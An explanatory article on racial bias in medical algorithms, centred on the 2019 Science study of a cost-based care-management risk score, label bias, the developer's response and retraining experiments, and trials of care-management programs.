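# Racial bias in medical algorithms and AI, from the 2019 care-management study to the dispute over corrections

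## How health algorithms rank patients, and what was reported in 2019

Medical algorithms are formulas and computer models that turn facts about a patient into a number, a category or a piece of advice. Some are short enough to work out by hand, like the equation that converts a blood test into an estimate of kidney function. Others are machine-learning models, which developers fit to many past records. The newest are language models that answer a doctor's question in prose. Researchers use the phrase "racial bias" for several different faults in these algorithms, but it roughly means that an algorithm serves patients of one race worse than patients of another race with the same medical need.

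The best-known case concerns software that picks patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in the journal Science in October 2019, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

### From past records to a place in a program

Many American health systems (networks of hospitals and clinics under one management) run care management programs for people with complicated illnesses. Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the Science paper, described how these programs help someone with diabetes and heart disease, who is likely to be in the hospital a lot, in an interview published as *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* (Chakradhar, 2019). The program might provide a dedicated nurse who can tell the patient whether to come in, or a special desk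 to go to instead of the emergency room. Health systems also have money at stake, because newer contracts with insurers pass some of the financial risk for the cost and quality of care to hospitals and doctors, Government Technology reported in *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

Nurses and appointment slots are expensive, so places in the program are limited. Ideally, a health system would give them to the patients who would gain the most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the program, which is a hard causal question. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. They then have to predict which patients those are, and companies sell software for that.

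The software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined starts from a year of insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. A model combines these into a risk score, a number that ranks patients by a predicted outcome. Developers train the model on earlier patients whose outcomes they already know. The recorded outcome they train it to predict is called the label.

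The health system then needs a threshold for acting on the scores, and the hospital in the Science study had two. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For those above the 55th percentile, it alerted the patient's primary care doctor, who saw background information and decided whether enrollment made sense. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the yearly records in the sample, so even a score in the top 3% did not guarantee a place. Because percentiles are ranks, moving one patient above a threshold moves another below it.

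Insurance claims don't record how much care a patient needs, so developers must choose something the claims do record as a proxy, or stand-in, for need. This software used the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. Ziad Obermeyer, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American for its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that developers like cost because it sums up many needs in one number, many data sets include it, and the data don't have to be cleaned first.

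The example below defines the other terms using ten invented patients, five from group A and five from group B. Each patient's score is the predicted cost of their care next year, and the model flags anyone who scores above $10,000.

| Patient | Score (predicted cost) | Actual cost | Seriously ill? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | $12,000 | $11,000 | Yes | Yes |
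| A3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | No | Yes |
| A4 | $4,000 | $5,000 | No | No |
| A5 | $4,000 | $3,000 | No | No |
| B1 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | $4,000 | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| B3 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Yes | No |
| B4 | $4,000 | $3,000 | No | No |
| B5 | $4,000 | $4,000 | No | No |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, here serious illness. It is 40% in group A and 60% in group B. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. The model flags both sick patients in group A but only one of the three in group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, which is one in three for group A and zero for group B.

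Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes, and a model is calibrated by race when the same score goes with the same average outcome in each racial group. This model is calibrated by race for cost. In both groups, patients with a $12,000 score went on to cost $12,000 on average, and patients with a $4,000 score cost $4,000. It is not calibrated for serious illness, because among patients with a $4,000 score, half of those in group B are seriously ill and nobody in group A is. An analyst who checked only cost would approve the model, which would continue to miss two of the three sickest people in group B. Obermeyer and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern in real records. They also noted that a model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

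### What the records mean by race

Researchers who compare patients by race usually take each patient's race from hospital files. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' self-reported race and ethnicity. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, excluded other patients who named a race or ethnicity other than White, such as Hispanic, and counted the rest as White. This gave them two separate groups to compare but, as the researchers acknowledged, ruled out studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

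Racial categories are social. The U.S. government describes those in its data standard as a "sociopolitical construct" with no biological or genetic basis, meant to record race as people report it or as someone else observes it. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, takes a similar view. Human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps between racial groups. Some variants cluster by geography, so certain genetic diseases are more common in some racial groups, but the link to race is loose. Sickle cell trait, which many Americans think of as a Black condition, follows the global distribution of malaria and occurs in people of various races. An earlier National Academies report, summarized by Lowry (2023) in *Researchers Need to Rethink and Justify How and Why*, said geneticists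 should stop using race as a proxy for genetic variation.

Race is still useful in a study of bias. How a society classifies people affects how they live and what care they get, and researchers cannot measure a gap between groups without recording who belongs to each. The 2025 committee endorsed using race to track disparities but warned against treating group differences as biological causes.

The records also contain mistakes. Where data standards are lax, a clerk may record a patient's race just by looking at the patient. In *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, Klinger and colleagues compared electronic records with patients' own reports. The records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* surveyed 4,333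 parents and found that records gave the wrong race for up to one child in five at one health system and up to one in nine at two others. A survey of 117 patients in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found 13% disagreement with the records.

If a hospital lists some Black patients as White, and the mistakes are unrelated to how sick those patients are, the two recorded groups will look more alike than the real ones. A researcher would then tend to understate a gap between them rather than find one that doesn't exist. Mistakes that are related to illness, or to how often someone sees a doctor, could make the gap look larger or smaller.

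### The news of October 2019

Science released the paper on October 24, 2019. The report that many people remember is Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), a two-page news article by the journalist Heidi Ledford. Ledford interviewed Obermeyer and several outsiders. The epidemiologist Milena Gianfrancesco said such studies are rare because companies keep their algorithms private and researchers can seldom get the sensitive health data needed to test them. The computer scientist Rayid Ghani wanted researchers to compare any biased algorithm with the people who would otherwise make the decision. Ghani's team had done so in public health, criminal justice and education, and found the algorithms biased, but less so than the humans. Those analyses were unpublished, so readers could not check them.

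The Science paper did not name the software or its developer. On October 26, Nature updated Ledford's article to identify the developer as Optum, a health services company in Minnesota. It also added further comments from Obermeyer and a response from Optum, which called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". The Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal had already identified Optum in stories on October 24, which KFF Health News quoted in a press roundup dated October 25, *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019). Also on October 25, two New York State officials wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. Government Technology reported that they named the product, Impact Pro, and told the company to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

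Some early coverage misreported how the bias was reduced. Chakradhar wrote that the researchers had cut it by 84% by retraining the algorithm on biological data instead of insurance claims. According to the Science paper, they and the developer kept the same kinds of input and changed the label, which is what the algorithm was trained to predict, from future cost alone to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. On the paper's account, the bias came from the choice of label rather than from the input data.

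Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that, by industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply this class of commercial tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers people of every race and the products of several companies. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an abstract from the same project for a January 2019 conference, gave a figure of over 70 million for the single product. Chakradhar gave 100 million for that one algorithm, while Mullainathan, in the interview just below, used the same number for the whole category. The study itself covered just under 50,000 patients of one large academic hospital (6,079 Black and 43,539 White), and the developer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own records.

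The larger figures all count people whom the software scores, not Black patients who missed out on a place. If Black people made up 12% of the 200 million, as they did of the study's sample, the tools would score about 24 million Black people a year. Nature's headline is therefore defensible if "affected" means "ranked by a tool of this type". The number of Black patients who lost a place must be far smaller, because programs like the hospital's admit so few patients of any race.

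Obermeyer and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so the claim that every tool in its class has the same fault is an inference from the tools' shared design. The inference is plausible, because the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer told Nature that the problem lay with the whole system's approach and not with one company.

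### Several faults under one name

The 2019 case is an example of an algorithm with the wrong target. It used cost as a measure of illness, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients who are just as sick. The developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs, and the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

Some clinical formulas, by contrast, use race as an explicit input. A doctor enters the patient's recorded race along with age or a test result, and the formula's answer depends partly on race. The National Academies committee called this practice race correction or race adjustment, and found no consensus on whether medical decisions should use race. Removing race from a formula is easy, but the effects on patients can be hard to predict. This change would not have helped with Optum's software, which did not use race as an input.

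A model can also be less accurate for one group even if it is designed to detect the right disease and doesn't use race as an input. Software that reads chest scans might catch a smaller share of cases in Black patients than in White patients. A sensor might be less reliable on darker skin, and any calculation that uses its readings would then include the error.

Researchers can test directly whether a patient's stated race changes a language model's advice. They give the model the same case twice, altering only the race, and compare the answers. This kind of bias can appear even when the model has no fixed formula, threshold or score to inspect.

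## The Science study of a care-management algorithm

Before 2019, most researchers who looked for bias in commercial algorithms could compare a product's outputs for different groups but could only guess at what its developer had trained it to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, the label it was trained to predict, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace a gap between Black and White patients to its cause. They finished their analysis before contacting the developer, and they took no money from the company.

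### The patients and the comparison

The study's 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients were the hospital's primary care patients whose care fell under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years (one patient's data for one calendar year), of which there were 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the results. Commercial plans covered 71.2%, and Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, covered 28.8%.

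On average, the Black patients were slightly younger than the White patients (48.6 years versus 51.3) but sicker, with 1.90 active chronic illnesses versus 1.20. They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Their average risk score was only a little higher, at the 52nd percentile versus the 50th.

These averages mix patients at every level of risk, and a health system acts on individual scores. The researchers therefore asked whether Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be equally sick. They wrote the condition for no bias as

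E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, W and B stand for White and Black patients, and E is the average. This is calibration by race. The researchers measured Y during the year that the score was supposed to predict. They ran the test twice, with health as Y and then with cost.

### Sicker at the same score

The researchers measured health mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

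A count of conditions doesn't measure how severe they are, so the researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

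To give a sense of scale, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap would correspond to a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the blood sugar gap to a 30% difference. They based these figures on clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients, not on deaths at this hospital.

The program could have distorted the comparison if it quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled, because their results that year would partly reflect the extra care. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. Also, only 1.3% of the patient-years involved enrollment, so the program would have had little influence on averages across most of the score range.

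### Equal costs, unequal illness

The gap almost disappears when the outcome is cost. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost about 3% to 4% more at similar scores, so by this test the software treated the two groups nearly equally.

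The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Some illnesses cost more to treat than others, and when the researchers held constant the specific illnesses each patient had, the difference was $1,144.

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more illnesses. But their costs were still lower than expected for how sick they were. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests that they got less planned care and more care in a crisis.

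Obermeyer and colleagues discussed two likely reasons why spending differed, but did not test them. Poverty can keep insured people from getting care, for example if they have no transportation or can't leave a job or a child. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination or distrust. They cited a trial in Oakland in which Alsan, Garrick and Graziani randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care.

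Leaving race out of the inputs couldn't prevent this. A model that accurately predicted bills from diagnoses, past costs and other claims data would still give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient whose care cost more.

### The simulation behind the 46.5%

Of the patients whom the software automatically identified for the program, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that this share rose to 46.5% in a simulation where Black and white patients with the same risk score were equally sick.

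The simulation compares a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swaps them if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, describes this as progressively replacing healthier White patients with less healthy Black ones. The swaps stop when the patients at the margin are equally healthy.

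Here is a small version with ten invented patients and six places. Each swap replaces the healthiest White patient still above the line with the sickest Black patient still below it.

| Patient | Score | Chronic conditions | Has a place after the swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 1 | Above threshold | 1 | No |
| White 2 | Above threshold | 2 | No |
| White 3 | Above threshold | 4 | Yes |
| White 4 | Above threshold | 5 | Yes |
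| White 5 | Above threshold | 6 | Yes |
| Black 1 | Above threshold | 6 | Yes |
| Black 2 | Below threshold | 5 | Yes |
| Black 3 | Below threshold | 3 | Yes |
| Black 4 | Below threshold | 2 | No |
| White 6 | Below threshold | 5 | No |

White 1 trades places with Black 2, and White 2 trades with Black 3. White 3 keeps a place because the only Black patient still below the cutoff is healthier than White 3. The number of Black patients in the six places rises from one to three.

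White 6 has five chronic conditions but doesn't get a place, because the rule only moves Black patients up and White patients down. If the hospital gave the six places to the six sickest people, White 6 would get one instead of Black 3, and two of the six would be Black. The swapping rule can therefore produce a higher Black share than choosing by illness alone.

The simulation also depends on hindsight. It counts the conditions that patients turned out to have during the year, which a real model has to predict and will sometimes get wrong. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, which summarizes the study for Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, says that 46.5% of the identified patients would have been Black without the bias. That is correct only under the swapping rule. The figure expresses the size of the health gap at the threshold as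 a share of places, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by buying better software.

The swaps raised the share of Black patients at every threshold above the 50th percentile.

### Training the model on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own. The first predicted a patient's total cost for the year. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospitalizations. The third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

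The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* includes a checklist filled in for this study as a worked example, which gives the technical details from the study's appendix. Each model used 149 inputs from the previous year and was fitted with lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weight on each input and drops many inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They kept all of a patient's years on the same side of that split, so no model was tested on a patient it had been trained on. Like the commercial software, the models did not use race as an input.

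The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It gives the share of all costs and illness this group accounted for, which is a measure of accuracy, and the share of the group who were Black.

| What the model predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
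| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost reduced the top group's share of total costs by 4.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the cost model's share. It also raised the group's share of all active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8% and nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group. The two models were about equal on avoidable costs, since the half-point difference between them is small relative to the statistical uncertainty.

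Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the program's purpose. A health system that wants to forecast its total spending should keep the total-cost model. But Obermeyer and colleagues noted that care management programs mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in the hospital, while increasing spending on things like primary care and help at home. For these programs, the avoidable-cost model does better than the total-cost model on both of the outcomes that matter most, and it also flags more Black patients.

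The 26.7% figure is a much better guide to what retraining can achieve than the 46.5% figure. The right comparison is with the 14.1% from the researchers' own cost model, which they built in the same way, rather than the 17.7% from the commercial software, which its developer had trained on a national data set.

### How little doctors corrected

Optum objected in a statement to Nature, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that the cost model was "just one of many data elements" meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. Doctors at this hospital reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so they had a chance to select sick Black patients whose scores were too low.

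Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrollment, in which 19.2% of patients were Black, with simulations of other ways to fill the same number of places. In one simulation, they kept the real enrollment rate at each percentile of the score but chose the patients within each percentile at random. This is what enrollment would look like if doctors followed the score and ignored everything else about a patient, including race.

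| How patients get a place | Black patients | Share of total costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

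Random selection would have given a program that was 18.3% Black, compared with the reported 19.2%. Enrollment covered about 1,300 patient-years, so the 0.9-point difference amounts to about a dozen patient-years. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but its own test gives a P value of 0.83, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The paper's summary of the sample also puts the Black share of the program at 18.2%, which would remove the difference. I think the safer reading is that the data show no clear correction.

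Even with the biased score in place, the program could have enrolled sicker patients. The people who enrolled had about the same share of the hospital's chronic conditions as randomly chosen patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions from those same score groups would have nearly doubled that share and made the program 26.9% Black.

Enrollment depended on more than doctors' decisions. Eligibility also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance, and the simulations could not account for all such factors. A doctor might also have had good reasons that a count of conditions misses, such as knowing which patients would answer a nurse's calls. The result shows that this hospital's process as a whole did not fix the score's bias, but we can't tell from it how much of that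 was due to doctors' judgment.

### The developer's replication and repair

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

This is strong evidence that the problem wasn't limited to one hospital, especially since the developer had little reason to want that result. But the count is hard to interpret on its own because the paper doesn't give the number of Black patients in the national data, which readers would need to work out the gap per person.

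The researchers and the developer then tested their repair, which replaced the cost label with the combined index of health and cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, which is where the 84% in the news coverage comes from. (Chicago Booth's summary gives 86%, but the two counts work out to 84%.)

The repaired model did well on a measure that resembled its new label. According to Chicago Booth, the health part of the index predicted active chronic conditions, and the researchers judged the repair by counting active chronic conditions, so a large improvement is to be expected. A harder test would compare the blood pressure and blood sugar of Black and White patients with the same new score, but the researchers report no such test of the repaired model in the paper. They also don't report how many more Black patients the new version would flag, or how much accuracy it lost in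 predicting cost.

In October 2019 this was still an experiment, so the 84% figure describes a test on the developer's data, not a measured change in who got care. Obermeyer and colleagues said they were continuing to work with the developer, without pay, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. They also warned that other developers might respond differently.

### Private records and a synthetic copy

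The hospital's records are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the original analysis, but Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and a synthetic data set. Its artificial patients have characteristics that are related to each other in much the same way as those of the real patients. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues used the synthetic data to repeat the retraining experiments and got "similar, but not identical results". Changing the label altered the racial makeup of the 3% of patients with the highest scores by more than 10 percentage points, while most accuracy measures moved by less than 5.

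Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tried blending the three predictions. They found that the mix that put the most Black patients in the top group was 95% chronic conditions, 5% total cost and no avoidable cost. The weights mattered less for the sickest patients. More than half of the people selected in the top 10% were the same whatever the weights.

Removing inputs from a model can also help, which is useful when a developer has no good measure of illness to use as a label. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used the synthetic data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and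 more Black patients. But the larger model included race, which the commercial software did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much that software would improve without the inputs that don't describe current health.

A synthetic copy can't fill gaps in the original study. REFORMS lists several details that Obermeyer and colleagues did not report, including how much data was missing, whether they excluded any patients, and why patients at this hospital should resemble those elsewhere in the country. The developer's replication partly addresses the last point, but only for people with commercial insurance. The main comparison also covers just two racial groups, so it doesn't measure any gap for Hispanic or Asian patients.

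The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't measure how much each patient would have gained from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the software passed over sicker people, and it is reasonable to assume that many of them would have benefited more than the healthier people who got in. Later researchers who use the data have had to make similar assumptions. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) judges a simulated program by how many of its patients have at least a set number of chronic illnesses. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses a made-up benefit score based half on chronic illnesses and half on avoidable costs.

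## When an algorithm predicts a stand-in for illness

The fault in the 2019 software is called label bias. A label is biased when it departs from what the developer really wants to predict, by different amounts in different groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines it as a systematic mismatch between the two whose form depends on the group. If H is a patient's true illness and L is the recorded label, then on average an unbiased label satisfies

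E[L | H, W] = E[L | H, B]

This test compares the labels of equally ill patients, whereas the calibration test in the Science study compared the illness of patients with equal scores.

A label can be badly wrong without being biased in this sense. If billing clerks made random typing errors, the averages for Black and White patients would stay the same. If every illness cost half as much to treat, all the scores would fall but the ranking wouldn't change.

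### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a White patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. Suppose also that a model scores patients by their predicted bills, and that its predictions are exactly right.

| Chronic conditions | Score, White patient | Score, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $9,600 |
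| 5 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 6 | $18,000 | $14,400 |

A White patient with a score of $12,000 has four conditions, while a Black patient with the same score has five. If a program admits everyone who scores at least $12,000, a White patient with four conditions gets in but a Black patient with four does not. At any given score, Black patients have 1.25 times as many conditions as White patients (3,000 ÷ 2,400).

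More data or a better algorithm can't close this gap, because the model already predicts costs without error. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Real spending doesn't rise by a fixed amount per condition, so the actual gap varies with the score. At the hospital's threshold it was 26%, close to the 25% in this example.

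### Why deleting race does not help

The model in the example doesn't need race as an input. If patients' health is stable, it can predict next year's bill from last year's. A Black patient with five conditions who had a $12,000 bill last year gets a $12,000 score this year, because past spending already reflects the racial gap in spending.

The result changes if the developer also removes past bills, leaving only the number of conditions. Suppose half the patients at each level of illness are Black. The best prediction of cost is then $2,700 per condition for everybody, so every patient with four conditions scores $10,800. If the developer put race back in, the model would again predict $3,000 per condition for one group and $2,400 for the other, and the bias would return. Deleting race therefore helps only if the other inputs don't reveal how much the health system tends to spend on a patient,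 and insurance claims reveal a lot about that.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when a developer should drop an input. Let Z be the input in question and X all the others. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z makes the prediction of true illness at least as accurate whenever

Cov(H, Z | X) and Cov(L, Z | X) have opposite signs

In words, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, Z goes with more illness but lower cost, or with less illness but higher cost. For example, if two patients had the same bills last year but one lives near many specialists, that patient will probably have higher bills next year. The same patient is also probably the healthier of the two, because people with easy access to care can run up the same bills with less illness. Adding distance to specialists to a cost model would therefore move the healthier patient up the list.

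A developer who uses cost as a stand-in often has no record of true illness, so they can't calculate the first covariance and have to make assumptions about what determines patients' bills.

Adding race to the 2019 software would probably not have helped much either. Black patients had costs 3% to 4% higher than White patients with the same score, so including race would have raised their scores by roughly that much, far too little to offset 26% more illness.

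### Optum's defense

Optum gave a fuller reply to the study in a 2020 magazine story, Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* Its spokesperson, Tyler Mason, wrote that the researchers had "grossly mischaracterized a cost-prediction algorithm" because one health system had used it incorrectly. He said the recommended use was to estimate patients' future costs, not to help doctors make decisions about care, and that the algorithm "does not result in racial bias when used for that purpose".

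Mason was right about the last point, and Obermeyer agreed. Whether a label is biased depends on what the user wants to know. Cost is the right label for an insurer that only needs to set aside money for next year's bills, but it is biased when someone uses it to decide who is sick.

The claim that only one health system did this is much weaker. Obermeyer told Undark that everyone knew the software predicted cost, but that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". A large trial supports his account. In *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025) describe how a national insurer chose people for a nurse's help in 2018 and 2019. They had to be in the top 5% for spending over the previous 12 months, and the insurer's own models had to predict that they would stay there. Optum had also told Nature earlier that the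 cost model was one of several elements meant to guide the selection of patients, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the hospital had misused it.

### Saving money as a goal

A health system may run these programs partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that as a reasonable aim. But a program saves money only by preventing costs, and the most expensive patients don't always have the most preventable costs. Suppose one patient is due for $60,000 of scheduled cancer treatment and another will probably need $20,000 of emergency care for badly controlled asthma. A nurse who calls every week can't do much about the first bill but might prevent part of the second. Even someone who cares only about money should therefore prefer the avoidable-cost model from the 2019 experiments.

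### Illnesses that no doctor has recorded

The proposed replacement for cost, a count of chronic conditions, has a similar weakness. A condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that substandard care and barriers to access both leave illnesses out of medical data. Suppose a Black patient has five conditions but a doctor has found only four. A model that perfectly predicts recorded conditions would give this patient the same score as a White patient who has four conditions, all of them diagnosed, even though the Black patient has one more.

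*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example with diabetes. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with the disease, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its scores with a better measure, which counted anyone who had either a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its inputs.

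This objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to go back to predicting cost. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the 2019 study understated how much sicker they were than white patients with the same score. The study's blood pressure and blood sugar results are a partial check because they don't depend on a recorded diagnosis, though patients still have to come in to be measured. The retraining experiments suggest that recorded conditions, though imperfect, are a better label than total cost.

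*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) argues more generally that removing bias from one proxy for health may leave it in others. A developer could check for this without replacing the whole data set. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller sample when measuring everyone is too expensive. For example, a health system could offer blood tests to a few thousand randomly chosen members. That sample might be too small to train a model on but large enough to show whether the recorded diagnoses miss more disease in one group than in another.

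### Whether the sickest patients benefit most

The sickest patients may not gain the most from a care program, although health systems assume they do. They can be too sick for a nurse's visits to make a difference, or have problems that the program doesn't address. The harm to patients in the 2019 study therefore depends partly on whether the program worked, because patients lose little by missing a program that doesn't.

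Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in their Science paper that these programs were "widely considered effective". A few months later, a trial in Camden, New Jersey, cast doubt on this. The trial tested the Camden Coalition's "hotspotting" program, which used hospital data to find the people with the most admissions. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients, about 55% of them Black, to the program or to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the program's patients at home, went with them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

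Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program's patients had returned to the hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points lower to 7.6 points higher with the program, so a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible.

The trial also showed why people had believed in the program. Admissions in the program group were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, but they fell by a similar amount in the group that got usual care. This is regression to the mean, in which people who enter a program during an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway. Before the trial, the evidence for the Camden program included a before-and-after comparison of just 36 patients.

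Later trials are mixed, but mostly discouraging about hospital use:

- The insurer's trial described by Duru and colleagues covered 93,379 people and found no effect on hospital admissions, emergency visits or total cost. The help came mainly by phone, and only 26% of those assigned to it took part. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who would take part if offered the program, and again found no benefit.
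- A county program in Contra Costa, California, offered a year of help with social needs to Medicaid patients. Hospital admissions were 11% lower in the group offered help. But the savings covered only about a sixth of the program's cost, according to Fierce Healthcare, in *Study: Health system's social needs program reduced utilization*.
- *Ambulatory Intensive Care for Medically Complex Patients at a Health Care Clinic*, a trial at a clinic for people experiencing homelessness, found no reduction in hospital stays or emergency visits after six months. The patients did report better health and social functioning.

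The patients in Camden were much poorer than those in the 2019 study, and programs vary in how much they offer, so none of these results applies directly to that study's patients. The results still make it less likely that the biased scores caused large numbers of avoidable hospital stays. Patients who missed out on a program may have lost other things, such as easier access to a doctor or better self-reported health.

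A reanalysis of the Camden data, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of who might benefit. It used information from before the random assignment to predict how likely each patient was to participate actively. Among the 20% most likely to do so, 19.0% of program patients returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of those with usual care. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the subgroup had only 156 patients, the researchers tried many subgroups and time periods, and three of the five researchers worked for the Camden Coalition.

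The patients most likely to take part had fewer recent hospital admissions than average, but more chronic lung and kidney disease. If they did benefit more, recent hospital use would be a poor guide to benefit, and illness might be a better one.

But predicting engagement could create a new racial gap. Black patients made up 55% of the trial but 45% of this subgroup, while the Hispanic share rose from 30% to 53%. Arrest history and housing were among the strongest predictors of who took part. A program that used them to choose patients would favor people with more stable lives. Excluding the others would require evidence that they couldn't benefit from a different kind of help.

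The objection is sound, but it applies to predicting cost at least as much as to predicting illness. To predict benefit directly, developers need data from trials in which some patients get the program and similar patients don't. They also need to decide what counts as a benefit, and that choice can introduce label bias too.

### Training on knee pain instead of X-ray grades

Research on knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, shows how much a different label can matter. Radiologists usually grade its severity on an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grades may miss damage inside the knee.

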